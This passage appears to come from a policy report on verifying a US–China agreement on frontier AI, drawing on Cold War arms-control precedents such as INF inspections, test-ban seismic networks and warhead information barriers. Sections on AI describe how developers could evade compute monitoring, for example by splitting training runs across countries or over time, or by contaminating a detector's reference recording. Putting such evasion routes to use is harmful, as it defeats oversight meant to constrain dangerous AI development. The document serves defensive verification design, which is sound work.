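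By then senators were also arguing about a Soviet combat brigade in Cuba, which American intelligence had been slow to find. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December, and on 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to delay its debate, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. The United States never ratified SALT II. Because the Senate did not vote, nobody can say how many votes the treaty lost over the monitoring sites in Iran, but their loss gave opponents an argument months before the invasion.

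### How the INF hosts gave their consent

The INF Treaty of 1987 needed more from host countries than SALT II had. Soviet inspectors would enter American missile bases in five NATO countries, and American inspectors would enter Soviet bases in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, though none of these seven countries was a party to the treaty.

While the United States negotiated the treaty with Moscow, it also negotiated an agreement to secure the consent of Belgium, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Britain, according to The White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988). The six governments signed this agreement in Brussels on 11 December 1987, three days after the superpowers signed the treaty. Each then had to approve it under its own constitution and notify the others. The agreement took effect on 1 June 1988, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's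 *Agreement among the United States of America and the Kingdom of Belgium* (1991), and its text tied that date to the treaty's entry into force.

This settled matters between the United States and its allies, but the inspectors would be Soviet, so the Soviet Union arranged to exchange diplomatic notes with each of the five. The United States exchanged matching notes with East Germany on 23 December and with Czechoslovakia on 5 January. By then, every host had agreed in writing, or was about to agree, to admit inspectors from the other side.

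The text of the Department of Defense's *Agreement Among the United States of America and the Kingdom of Belgium* shows how a visit would work:

1. The Soviet Union sent its list of inspectors in advance. A host had 15 days to object to anyone with a criminal record or a past expulsion, and issued visas within 25 days.
2. When the Soviet Union announced an inspection, the United States immediately told the host who was coming and when. The host had 90 minutes to approve the flight plan.
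3. The inspectors landed at a fixed airport, where host officials could examine their equipment and impound anything unrelated to the inspection.
4. The host learned which site the inspectors wanted at least an hour before they left the airport. It had to help them get there within nine hours of the Soviet request.
5. American escorts, who could include an official the host had nominated, stayed with the inspectors. An inspection could last 24 hours, with an extension of up to eight.

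The hosts took on no treaty obligations beyond those they expressly accepted. The United States remained fully responsible to the Soviet Union for compliance, and it promised not to amend the inspection rules in ways that affected the hosts without their agreement.

The five Western hosts had an easier decision than Turkey. Both superpowers were openly asking for access, so no host had to guess whether agreeing would anger Moscow. The treaty also confined inspections to specified sites, and the allied governments supported it. East Germany and Czechoslovakia are weaker evidence, because neither could easily refuse Moscow.

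### Where the chips are

An agreement on frontier AI would also need the consent of the states that host AI chips. Governments rarely publish how many chips their countries host, so the available figures mostly describe individual machines or announced plans.

In May 2025, American and Emirati leaders announced a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Saudi Arabia's King Abdullah University of Science and Technology has the fastest supercomputer in the Middle East, which ranked 22nd in the world in June 2026. Malaysia has a large concentration of data centres in Johor, next to Singapore. Norway is again a possible host, with a project near Narvik, announced in 2025, that was meant to hold 100,000 Nvidia processors by the end of 2026. Japan, South Korea, India, Britain and France also have large sites or plans for them.

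The host government often doesn't own the chips, and the owner may not be the user. KAUST runs its own machine, while G42, an Emirati company, runs systems in the Emirates. Elsewhere, an American cloud company may own the processors in a local firm's building and rent them to a developer in a third country. An inspector might need cooperation from all of these parties.

A developer can train a model abroad without moving any hardware by renting computers there. Its engineers log in from their home country, send code and training data over an encrypted connection, start the run, and download the model's weights (the numbers set during training) when it finishes. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes and fits on a single hard drive. The host sees a customer, a bill and heavy electricity use, but may not know what the customer trained.

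Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying the Stack* (2026) cites reporting that Chinese users may account for a significant share of demand for advanced chips in Southeast Asia, through commercial channels that hide their involvement. The consultancy sells monitoring services, so it has an interest in describing this as a serious problem. But American restrictions on Chinese access to foreign data centres suggest that the US government is worried too.

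### What a host would have to permit

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider how the United States and China might check each other's compliance. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. Applied to a site in an outside state, their methods would require the host to permit at least four things:

- Chip counts: inspectors would enter the building, count the processors and set up cameras to check that none left. The host would have to admit foreign officials and let them record what private companies own.
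- Logs: the operator would keep a register of which chips worked on which jobs, and for how long. Secrecy or data-protection law might stop it from showing the register to a foreign government, in which case the host would have to change the law.
- Power data: the site or its electricity supplier would report consumption. This is easy to collect and shows whether a site is busy, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it could reliably separate training from other work if a state were trying to deceive the monitors.
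- Visits: inspectors would return to compare the logs with the machines, sometimes at short notice. They might also ask to rerun part of a declared job on a computer that everyone trusted.

Much of the INF procedure could carry over, including the approved list of inspectors, the equipment check and the host's escort. Access to the buildings would be harder to arrange. INF inspectors visited military sites that belonged to one of the parties, whereas a commercial data centre might hold a bank's records and the host government's own work alongside an American training run. The host would therefore want a say in what inspectors could see.

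### How much one unmonitored site matters

The time a training run takes follows from simple arithmetic:

$$T = \frac{C}{N \times p \times u}$$

*C* is the training compute in FLOP, *N* is the number of chips, *p* is each chip's peak speed, and *u* is utilisation, the fraction of that speed the run achieves. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip released in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. With 1,000 of them at 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. With 10,000 it takes about three days.

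| H100-class chips | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 5,000 | 6 days | 58 days | 579 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

Existing rules suggest where a threshold might be set. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order, which Donald Trump later revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

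If the limit on training compute were 10²⁴ FLOP, a single unmonitored site with 10,000 chips could produce about ten prohibited models a month, so the agreement would need consent from nearly every country with a moderately sized cluster. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, the same site would need more than nine months to produce one model, and monitors could probably ignore a site with 1,000 chips unless it was working with other sites. A higher limit requires consent from fewer host countries but permits more powerful models.

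Brown's reassurance about missile tests would not help much with AI training runs. The United States could tolerate missing some of 20 flights because more would follow over the next few years, but a developer needs only one successful run, which may last a few days. Even inspectors who arrived nine hours after giving notice might find that the run had ended the week before. They would need continuous logs or cameras as well as occasional visits.

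Even without knowing the exact utilisation, monitors could use a reliable chip count to put a ceiling on how much computation a site could have done. For example, 1,000 H100s running constantly at full speed for 29 days would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. The ceiling would have to allow for lower-precision arithmetic, which roughly doubles an H100's speed.

A developer could also split a training run among countries. Suppose the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, and a developer performs 4 × 10²³ FLOP in each of Malaysia, Norway and the United Arab Emirates. The total is 20% over the limit, but each site is well below it. Monitors would find the breach only if all three hosts shared their logs and the monitors could tell that the jobs belonged to one model. If one host refused, the visible total would be 8 × 10²³ FLOP, and the run would appear to comply.

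The work can also be split over time. A developer could train a model for a week in one country, copy the partly trained model to another and continue there. To count the total correctly, monitors would need to know how much compute the model had already used when it arrived. Restarted runs could instead lead to overcounting, so someone has to decide whether abandoned work counts.

Splitting a run across distant sites can slow it down, because the sites must exchange data and may have to wait for each other. Scher and Thiergart still expect a state evading a limit to try it, and suggest that monitors may have to cover even relatively small data centres. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each could together reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month if they lost no time to communication, whereas one site alone would need 19 months.

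### Could chip owners' home governments do it without the host?

The United States already influences how some foreign data centres operate. Alvarez & Marsal, the security consultant that the US Commerce Department approved for KAUST, reports that KAUST built its controls around the conditions of an American export licence and that the US government validated the environment in which G42 runs its systems. The United States could require similar logs from American cloud companies wherever they operate, and China could do the same with Chinese companies.

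Technology might reduce the need for access further. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that prove their approximate location by how quickly they respond to servers around the world. Verifiers could then check where chips are without entering the building, roughly as satellites let them monitor missile silos. But this method would probably require better security than current chips have, since anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

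These measures would let Washington learn much of what was happening on American-owned chips. But a US–China agreement also has to satisfy Beijing, which would have little reason to accept American reports about American companies. Chinese inspectors would still need Norway's permission to enter a data centre there, just as Soviet inspectors needed Belgium's to enter an American base.

The home government can also control only the companies and chips within its reach. Huawei is expanding its cloud business in countries including Malaysia's neighbours Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, and American licences do not govern Huawei's own processors. Smuggled chips would not appear in an owner's declaration, and a host's own companies could buy older chips that have no location system.

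Even the existing arrangements depend on willing hosts. Alvarez & Marsal says KAUST and G42 both benefited from commitment by heads of state, and does not expect most later projects to have the same support. A host could cancel an inspector's visa or forbid local staff to hand over logs. The United States might respond by withholding chips, but verification would still need the host's consent, and withholding chips would not help with a run that had already finished.

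## Have outside states ever verified agreements between rivals?

Norway and China let American monitors use their territory, but the United States still judged for itself what the Soviet Union was doing. An outside verifier checks compliance itself and reports to both rivals. Egypt and Israel accepted one in their 1975 agreement. American civilians ran monitoring posts in the Sinai passes between the two armies, and the United States gave both sides the results of its reconnaissance flights. A multinational force has checked troop limits in the Sinai since 1982. No outside state has ever done this for the United States and the Soviet Union, or later Russia, though several offered.

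### The six-nation offer

Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania made the most detailed offer to help with verification. In October 1985, a month before Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first met, their leaders asked both men to stop nuclear tests for a year. They proposed "verification mechanisms on our territories" (United Nations, *Letter dated 30 October 1985 from the representatives of Argentina, Greece, India*, 1985). Shock waves from a large underground explosion travel through the Earth, so seismic stations in Sweden or India could detect many American and Soviet tests. Small explosions are much harder to detect from that distance.

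The six therefore proposed to move closer. On 7 August 1986 their leaders met in Ixtapa, Mexico, and adopted the Mexico Declaration with a technical plan attached. The United Nations' *Carta de fecha 14 de agosto de 1986 dirigida al Secretario General* (1986) reproduces the plan, which had three main parts:

- At the test sites in Nevada, Semipalatinsk and Novaya Zemlya, the six would help to install portable seismic stations, five to eight around each site, and run them for a first year. Instruments that close could detect a small fraction of a kiloton.
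- Elsewhere in the two countries, observers from the six would work at 20 to 30 existing stations in each. They would check that staff handled the instruments properly and reported all the data.
- Experts from the six would join inspections where a shallow earthquake might be mistaken for a test, and would help to inspect large chemical explosions.

That comes to 15 to 24 new stations and 40 to 60 existing ones. All eight governments would receive all the data from the test sites and could analyse it together. The plan did not say who would decide if they disagreed about a tremor. In 1962 the eight non-aligned states had wanted an international commission to assess such data, whereas the six were offering staff and equipment.

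Four of the six belonged to the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva, and submitted the plan there (Conference on Disarmament, 1986). The six also promised some work they could do without anyone's permission. They would quickly share data on suspected tests and publish yearly statistics on the tests they detected.

### How the superpowers replied

Gorbachev had stopped Soviet testing in August 1985 and wanted the United States to join him. Troyanovsky (1985) passed Gorbachev's first reply to the six on to the United Nations in *Letter dated 12 November 1985 from the Permanent Representative*. In it, Gorbachev said that the superpowers' own instruments could already detect explosions "without difficulty". He would consider other methods, including those the six had suggested, if the two countries agreed on a total ban. In March 1986 he told the six he could accept on-site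 inspection "if need be", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Extend A-Test Ban--as Long as U.S. Refrains*.

Gorbachev could easily welcome outside verifiers while Washington was refusing the ban they would verify. American government analysts thought he extended the Soviet testing halt in August 1986 to increase pressure on Reagan. Their report, in the Reagan Library's *USSR*, notes that he cited the six to show how much support he had abroad. But the halt also had a downside for him. The same analysts collected signs of unease in the Soviet military, including a general's remark that the side which stops testing "falls significantly behind".

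Reagan answered the six in a letter to Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi of India, which the National Security Archive (1986) has published. He wrote that while the United States and its allies relied on nuclear weapons for deterrence, "nuclear testing will continue to be required". He also distrusted halts without inspection, because the Soviet Union had ended the last one with some 40 explosions in a few weeks. He did not take up the offer of third-party verification, and instead described his own proposal for Soviet and American experts to measure explosions at each other's test sites.

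A week later Reagan gave Moscow the details in a statement (Reagan Library, 1986). The United States wanted to use a system called CORRTEX, which calculates the size of an explosion from how its shock wave spreads underground. This would help check compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground tests at 150 kilotons. CORRTEX suited a government that intended to keep testing, because it needs an explosion to measure.

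The United States had real concerns about verification, but they do not explain its refusal to join the halt. US officials objected that Moscow would allow visits only after a suspicious event, and they wanted regular checks and instruments calibrated to Soviet rock. Monitoring stations at the test sites would have partly met those objections. Yet the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Offer to Open Test Sites* reported that when Gorbachev offered to open his test sites if Washington joined the halt, the White House rejected the condition. Another White House statement in the Reagan Library said that a "moderate level" of testing was needed to keep American weapons reliable, safe and effective. Reagan also told a newspaper that it would be unfair to stop before the United States had tested its modernised weapons, since the Soviet Union had already tested its own. A spokesman repeated the refusal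 after the Ixtapa summit, according to *Reunión del Grupo de los Seis* (1986).

The Soviet Union resumed testing 18 months after it had stopped, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Calls for End to All Nuclear Testing*. The six met again in Stockholm in January 1988 and this time proposed that the United Nations monitor a ban, The Press' *Disarmament call* (1988) reported. By then the superpowers were dealing with each other directly, with no outside state taking part. They had opened talks on monitoring tests in November 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Begin Talks on Monitoring of A-Tests*, and in 1988 each measured an explosion at the other's test site.

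### The private seismic project

On 9 July 1986, before the six published their plan, seismologists from three American universities set up a station near the Semipalatinsk test site. It was the first of three there, and in *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*, Berger, Brune and colleagues expected three more to follow around the Nevada site. The project was based on an agreement between the Soviet Academy of Sciences and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group.

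In The Press' *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site* (1986), Thomas Cochran, who led the American side, said that pairs of American scientists would take turns staying at the site, and that the stations would run for a year before the two sides decided whether to continue. In the same article, Yevgeny Velikhov, the academy's vice-president, said the project was private because Washington had not proposed a joint one.

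Some seismologists had worried that a country could hide a test by setting it off during an earthquake. Peace Magazine's *A 'New Way of Thinking' in the Soviet Union* describes a recording Cochran showed in which an American test stood out clearly during an earthquake. A single recording cannot show how often a test could be hidden this way, but both governments lacked this kind of evidence.

The scientists probably gained access because they asked for little. They needed permission from Moscow, which wanted to prove that a ban was verifiable, but they did not need the United States to stop testing. Gorbachev soon cited their instruments as proof that he accepted international verification. But the scientists had no agreement to verify and no authority to declare that either country had broken one.

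Their results did not change American policy either. In 1986 a Soviet colonel announced that his country had detected 18 American tests since halting its own, three of them unannounced, and said this showed that a total ban could be verified. The State Department replied that verification was still a problem, according to the Los Angeles Times' *3 U.S. A-Tests Detected, Easing Verification Issue, Soviets Say*. The article *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* had already argued that the technical means to police a ban "unquestionably exist" and that the remaining issues were political.

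### The Group of Scientific Experts

Sweden had been working on the same problem for a decade by a slower route. In 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts at Sweden's suggestion. Its members came from NATO, the Warsaw Pact and non-aligned countries. Their task was to design a way to exchange seismic data. They left the question of whether to ban tests to the diplomats, so they could keep working through years when the superpowers were not negotiating a ban.

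Sweden was well suited to lead this work. *Swedish Disarmament Policy during the Cold War* (Jonter and Rosengren, 2012) credits the country with skilled diplomats and technical competence. Conference on Disarmament records from the 1980s list Ola Dahlman, a Swede, as the group's chairman.

In the group's design, each country would record tremors at its own stations and send the readings to its national centre. The national centres would pass these to a few international centres, which would combine them to work out where and when each tremor occurred. Every participating country could see all the data and would draw its own conclusions.

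United Nations documents describe two levels of seismic data. Level I was a short summary of each signal, sent routinely. Level II was the full recording of ground movement, which countries would supply on request. Full recordings are much more useful for telling explosions from earthquakes, but they were too large to send routinely over the networks of the time, and some governments were reluctant to share them.

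The group tested the design in stages. More than 30 countries took part in a first trial in 1984, which mostly used Level I data. According to a British minister in Hansard (1986), some countries blocked agreement on the group's future role at earlier meetings, but in July 1986 the experts agreed on a large trial with Level II data. The Soviet Union had proposed a system for sending such data promptly. The main part of that trial took place in 1991, and a third trial ran continuously as a prototype from January 1995.

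The group's work then contributed to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. During the negotiations, one of the group's working parties asked all its national delegations about stations that might join the monitoring network, according to Mykkeltveit and Kradolfer (1995). The treaty provides for 50 primary seismic stations, which send data continuously, and 120 auxiliary stations, which send it on request. An international data centre processes the recordings and makes them available to every member.

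Article II of the *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty*, as printed in Latvijas Vēstnesis, creates an organisation to carry out the treaty, including its verification provisions. Sweden had proposed an institution for a test ban as early as 1983, according to UNIDIR's *Verification of Disarmament or Limitation of Armaments*. Member states decide for themselves whether a tremor was a nuclear test; the organisation's staff do not rule on it. An on-site inspection would need the votes of at least 30 of the 51 members of the organisation's executive council.

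The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force because several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. But its monitoring network is working, and it detected all six North Korean nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. The network is the clearest case of smaller states shaping how the nuclear powers are monitored. However, the effort took 20 years, and Sweden eventually joined the treaty, with the same obligation not to test as every other member.

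### Checking a warhead without seeing inside it

A seismic station can show that a bomb went off and roughly how powerful it was, but very little about how it was built. Inspectors who check warheads, or plutonium removed from them, come much closer to learning the design. This makes the transparency–security trade-off severe, especially when the inspectors come from non-nuclear states, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars nuclear powers from helping those states build a bomb.

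After the Cold War, the United States and Russia both had more plutonium than they needed. In September 1996 they began the Trilateral Initiative with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The three aimed to find a way for the IAEA to confirm that surplus material from weapons had gone into storage and stayed there, even while its shape or composition was still secret.

The engineers' answer was an information barrier. A sealed container goes into a closed measuring system, where detectors record the gamma rays and neutrons coming from it. A computer checks the readings against a few agreed criteria, such as whether plutonium is present, whether it is weapons grade and whether its mass exceeds a minimum. Plutonium counts as weapons grade if its ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is no more than 0.1. The inspector sees a green light if the object passes and a red one if it fails.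 The detailed readings never leave the system, which shuts down if someone opens it.

Both the host and the IAEA had to trust the machine. The host wanted to examine it before use and keep it afterwards, to be sure that it could not leak secrets. The IAEA wanted to be sure that the host had not rigged the light to show green. One remedy is to build several identical machines and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take apart.

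American laboratories demonstrated prototypes, and lawyers drafted a model agreement for the IAEA's role. The partners ended the initiative in September 2002, and neither country ever put material under the system. Thomas Shea, who led the IAEA's work on it, has blamed a loss of interest under the new governments in Washington and Moscow. Some technical and legal details were unresolved, but the engineers had done enough to run a trial at a real storage site if both governments had wanted one.

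Britain and Norway started a related project in 2007 to find out how a country without nuclear weapons could help verify the dismantlement of warheads. In their first full exercise, in Norway in 2009, they swapped roles. Norway played Torland, a nuclear-armed country dismantling a warhead, and British inspectors represented Luvania, a country without nuclear weapons. The "warhead" contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium, so the exercise put no real secret at risk. The inspectors used seals, tags, photographs and a jointly designed information barrier to follow the object through dismantlement. A second exercise, in Britain in 2010, focused on how a host could let inspectors into a sensitive site without showing them too much.

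The two governments reported to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in 2010 that inspectors from a non-nuclear state could take part without learning how to make a weapon. In the exercises, inspectors could follow an object from one room to the next, but they could not prove that it had been a real warhead to begin with. The information barrier could only confirm that the object had the properties the host had declared, which a well-made fake might share.

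Britain and Norway were also NATO allies. Nobody was trying hard to cheat or steal a design, so the exercises tested procedures and instruments under fairly easy conditions. The United States and Sweden later joined them, and the four ran a larger exercise at a British air base in 2017. Russia and China, whose trust would be hardest for an outside verifier to win, did not take part.

### When do rivals believe a third party?

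The political scientist Andrew Kydd argues in *Which Side Are You On?* (2003) that a mediator must be at least partly on a state's side for that state to believe its warning that a rival is ready to fight. Suppose two rivals are bargaining, and each is unsure whether the other would rather fight than give way. A mediator who knows the answer could prevent a war. But a mediator who only wants peace has a reason to tell each side that its rival is ready to fight, even when this is false, because a frightened state makes concessions. Both sides know this, so neither believes the mediator. A state can believe a mediator that is partly on its side because that mediator would not want it to concede for nothing.

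Something similar could happen with inspections. Suppose a verifier finds a breach. If *L* is what the verifier itself loses when the breach goes unpunished, and *D* is what it loses if the agreement collapses, it has a reason to report the breach honestly only when

$$L > D$$

A country that cares about little besides keeping the agreement alive has a small *L* and a large *D*, so the rivals should expect it to explain away evidence of cheating. An ally of one rival has a large *L* when the other rival cheats, but perhaps a small one when its ally does. For both rivals to believe it, a verifier would have to fear cheating by either of them. Kydd's later paper, *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (2006), studies mediators who vouch for each side's good intentions, which is closer to what a verifier does, and finds that bias is harmful.

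By this reasoning, Washington should have been wary of the six, who had campaigned for a halt to testing and might not have wanted to announce that it had failed. But Kydd's model is about claims that the listener cannot check. The six proposed to give American seismologists the recordings, so the United States would have had to trust the observers only to prevent tampering with the instruments. The Group of Scientific Experts avoided the problem in the same way. Reagan's reply also did not accuse the six of bias, so Kydd's theory describes a problem they might have met later but does not explain why they failed.

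When the evidence is itself secret, it cannot all be shared. Johannes Hörner, Massimo Morelli and Francesco Squintani show in *Mediation and Peace* (2015) how a third party can help by passing on only part of what it learns. In their model, two rivals are dividing something valuable, and each privately knows whether it is strong or weak. Each reports its strength to the mediator in confidence. The mediator then recommends a division, and either side may reject it and go to war.

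Some made-up numbers show why holding information back can help. Say the prize is worth 1, and war destroys a fifth of it. Two equally strong states would each expect 0.4 from a war. A strong state has a 75% chance of beating a weak one, so it would expect 0.6. If it knew its rival was weak, it would therefore refuse an equal split, which gives it 0.5. Now suppose the mediator sometimes recommends an equal split when both are strong and sometimes when only one is. A strong state that hears this recommendation, and thinks the chance of a weak rival is *x*, expects a war to bring

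$$0.6x + 0.4(1-x) = 0.4 + 0.2x$$

It accepts the split as long as this is no more than 0.5, which means *x* can be at most one half. If the mediator had passed on everything it knew, a strong state facing a weak one would have rejected anything below 0.6. The two could still have agreed on an uneven split, but a weak state would then have had more to gain by telling the mediator that it was strong, and the mediator needs honest answers. Hörner, Morelli and Squintani find that a mediator who can only recommend does as well in their model as an arbitrator whose decisions are binding. This result depends on the mediator keeping confidences and sticking to a rule about what it reveals.

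The information barrier follows the same principle of partial disclosure but goes further, because even the inspector never learns the secret. The two sides therefore don't have to trust the inspector to keep it, though they still have to trust the machine. The third-party monitor that Coe and Vaynman proposed, which would see everything but report only on compliance, is closer to the mediator in the model, but no one tried it in any of the superpower cases.

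The United Nations inspections in Iraq in the 1990s show how an outside monitor could lose credibility. In January 1999 The Washington Post and The Boston Globe reported that American intelligence had used the inspectors' operation to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. A government that expects such spying will treat an outside inspector as its rival's spy, even if the inspector's reports are impartial.

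### What acceptance required

Competence was the easiest condition to meet. Sweden had good seismologists, the IAEA had experienced inspectors, and Norway learned to handle an information barrier within a few years. Outsiders gained most from their expertise when they used it before anyone had to judge compliance. The Group of Scientific Experts spent years building methods that both blocs had tested, so the treaty's negotiators could adopt much of a system that already worked.

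Trust from both sides was harder to earn, and the more successful designs needed less of it. Open seismic data let each government make its own judgement. Where secrecy made open data impossible, engineers tried to replace trust in the inspectors with equipment that both sides could examine. The Trilateral Initiative is encouraging because American and Russian experts worked with an international body on material from their own weapons. However, it is evidence only about a design, since neither government relied on the system to judge the other.

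But no verifier could help when a government did not want the limit. The United States refused to stop testing in 1986, and better seismic stations would not have changed that. The Trilateral Initiative had workable technology by 2002, but its sponsors had lost interest.

Even rivals that want a limit have little reason to let outsiders verify it if they can tolerate inspections by each other. When the superpowers wanted better checks on the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, they sent their own experts to each other's test sites. An outside verifier is most useful when both rivals want an agreement but cannot safely let each other inspect what it covers, as with plutonium from warheads.

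## Could an outside state verify a US–China agreement on AI?

A frontier model is as hard to inspect as plutonium from a warhead, because anyone who copies the model's weights has the model. In Daley's reference case, the United States and China would each have to check the other's declared training runs without exposing its own laboratories. An outside state could do some of the checking, or provide a building where the two countries do it together.

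### What inspectors would have to check

Scher and Thiergart examine three tasks that fit the reference case. Inspectors would have to locate the AI chips, confirm that known chips are not being used for a prohibited training run, and confirm that reported model tests are genuine.

Location comes first because a developer could train an undeclared model on chips that nobody has counted. Inspectors also need evidence of what the counted chips are doing, though they may not have to verify every hour of work. If they can verify a share *v* of a site's chip time over a period *t*, the remaining time is too short to hide a run of size *C* as long as

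$$(1-v)\,N\,p\,u\,t < C$$

where *N*, *p* and *u* are again the number of chips, their peak speed and their utilisation. In a year, 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations. To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP, inspectors would have to verify about 92% of the chip time. To rule out 10²⁶ FLOP, 21% would be enough. But a developer might combine unverified time from several sites. With ten sites of this size, inspectors would need to verify 92% of all the chip time to rule out 10²⁶ FLOP, and more than 99% to rule out 10²⁵.

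The reference case limits undeclared compute, so it does not strictly need model tests. The two governments might still want them, because compute is an imperfect measure of what a model can do. Scher and Thiergart point out that these tests must be run on the right model, protect both sides' secrets and measure the property in question. If no one checked that the right model was being tested, a company could pass by submitting a weaker version.

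### People with access

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as three complementary approaches to these tasks. Researchers from the United States, China and Britain wrote the paper, which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November. Other researchers and companies are already developing methods that seem to fit these approaches, and an outside state could contribute something different to each.

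Oversight generally means letting people see sites, records or staff and report what they find. On 16 November, OpenAI began a private version by signing agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. The blogger thezvi explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the assessors can see some of what OpenAI's own researchers see, such as source code, training data and unfinished models. Apollo will have six people working inside the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Thezvi thinks this still falls short of the "employee-level access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

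Foreign inspectors would need legal authority that neither country currently provides. In The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, the analyst Poe Zhao explains that Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind public AI services. But Chinese rules give no independent evaluator a continuing role while a model is in development. No US federal law requires developers to tell the government about dangerous capabilities, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*.

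If both governments changed their laws, an outside state could supply the inspectors, so that neither rival had to admit the other's experts. But the inspectors would remember what they saw. Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a person's memory, unlike a computer's, cannot be wiped. They suggest that human assessors give only one yes-or-no answer per judgement and then accept restrictions, such as a ban on working for any government or leading AI company for some years. In an extreme case, assessors might have to live and work in isolation for years, which they consider unworkable in most situations. Even the milder ban would burden a small country, which might have only a few dozen people with the right skills.

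### Proof from the computation itself

Proof-based methods try to make the evidence convincing whoever presents it. Many of them start with a cryptographic commitment, a short string that a computer calculates from a file:

$$c = H(m, r)$$

Here *m* is the file, *r* is a random number that stops anyone from guessing the contents, and *H* is a function that gives a completely different result if a single character changes. An American laboratory could send *c* to Beijing during a training run and keep *m* secret. If it later showed *m* and *r* to a verifier, the verifier could recalculate *c* and confirm that the laboratory had not rewritten the file.

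A commitment cannot show that the file was accurate in the first place. To check this, a verifier could rerun randomly chosen pieces of the declared training and see whether the results match. If a developer falsifies a fraction *f* of the pieces, the chance that *n* reruns catch at least one is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With 5% falsified, 60 reruns would catch the developer about 95% of the time, assuming every rerun of a false piece exposes it. Reruns can only test work that the developer declared, so inspectors would still need to account for the rest of the chip time.

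Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is optimistic about a more ambitious method, cryptographic proof. Dong notes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Harack and colleagues agree that such "zero-knowledge" proofs would be close to ideal, but the proofs require an enormous amount of computing, and nobody knows whether they can answer most of the questions a treaty would raise. If they required far less computing, the United States and China could check each other's proofs at home, and an outside state would have much less to do. Reruns, by contrast, require someone to provide a computer that both sides trust with the secret files.

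Much of the current work aims to verify the simpler claim that a group of chips is only running finished models (inference) and not training new ones. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification to pace frontier AI* (Lui, 2026) explains that this could support a worldwide pause on training. The reference case lets training continue, so verifiers would also have to check that a declared training run kept to its terms, which Lui considers arguably more demanding.

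### Instruments on the hardware

Infrastructure-based methods monitor chips, cables and buildings. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, think that within about a year the United States could introduce better checks on where exported chips are, who uses them and what they are used for. Accredited private auditors could do some of the checking. Those auditors would be enforcing American export rules, so China would want a say in choosing the auditors for a treaty. Both countries might accept firms or agencies from a third country.

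Other instruments measure what a chip is doing. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a current sensor to record 23.4 hours of a GPU idling, training and running models. He fitted a detector to the permitted work alone, so that it would flag anything unusual. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training he had disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 bursts of training that he hid among ordinary inference, typically within three seconds. This is much better than Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024 from power data.

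The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate from, but if the rate held, a site with 10,000 separately monitored GPUs would produce over 1,100 false alarms an hour. Monitors would need some way to combine the signals. A more serious weakness is that an operator could secretly run training while the monitors made their reference recording of permitted work. The detector could then miss hidden training without showing any fault. An outside state would be well suited to supervising those recordings, because the work requires skilled technicians for only a short time and reveals little about the models.

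An outside state could also help monitor network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record the data that enters and leaves a cluster without relying on a processor that both rivals trust. Harack and colleagues suggest that each rival install its own recording device and that a credible third party supply another. All the devices would calculate commitments from the same traffic, and a mismatch would alert everyone. The third device suggests which one is faulty, which a mismatch between only two devices can't do. This helps only if the devices are independent. China would not be reassured if an American recorder and a British one matched each other but not its own.

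Somebody also has to interpret the evidence. Outside experts could investigate whether an alarm came from a broken sensor or an undeclared training run, and publish their reasoning. The two governments would probably keep the final decision on whether either had breached the agreement, as members of the test-ban treaty do.

None of these instruments helps much with a site that inspectors don't know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) claims that states can detect a secret facility with computing power equal to 10,000 H100s, but it relies on a single analysis for this. A facility of that size could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in a month. The paper warns that legal and commercial barriers, and objections over sovereignty, may limit verification before the technology does.

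### How a shared data centre would work

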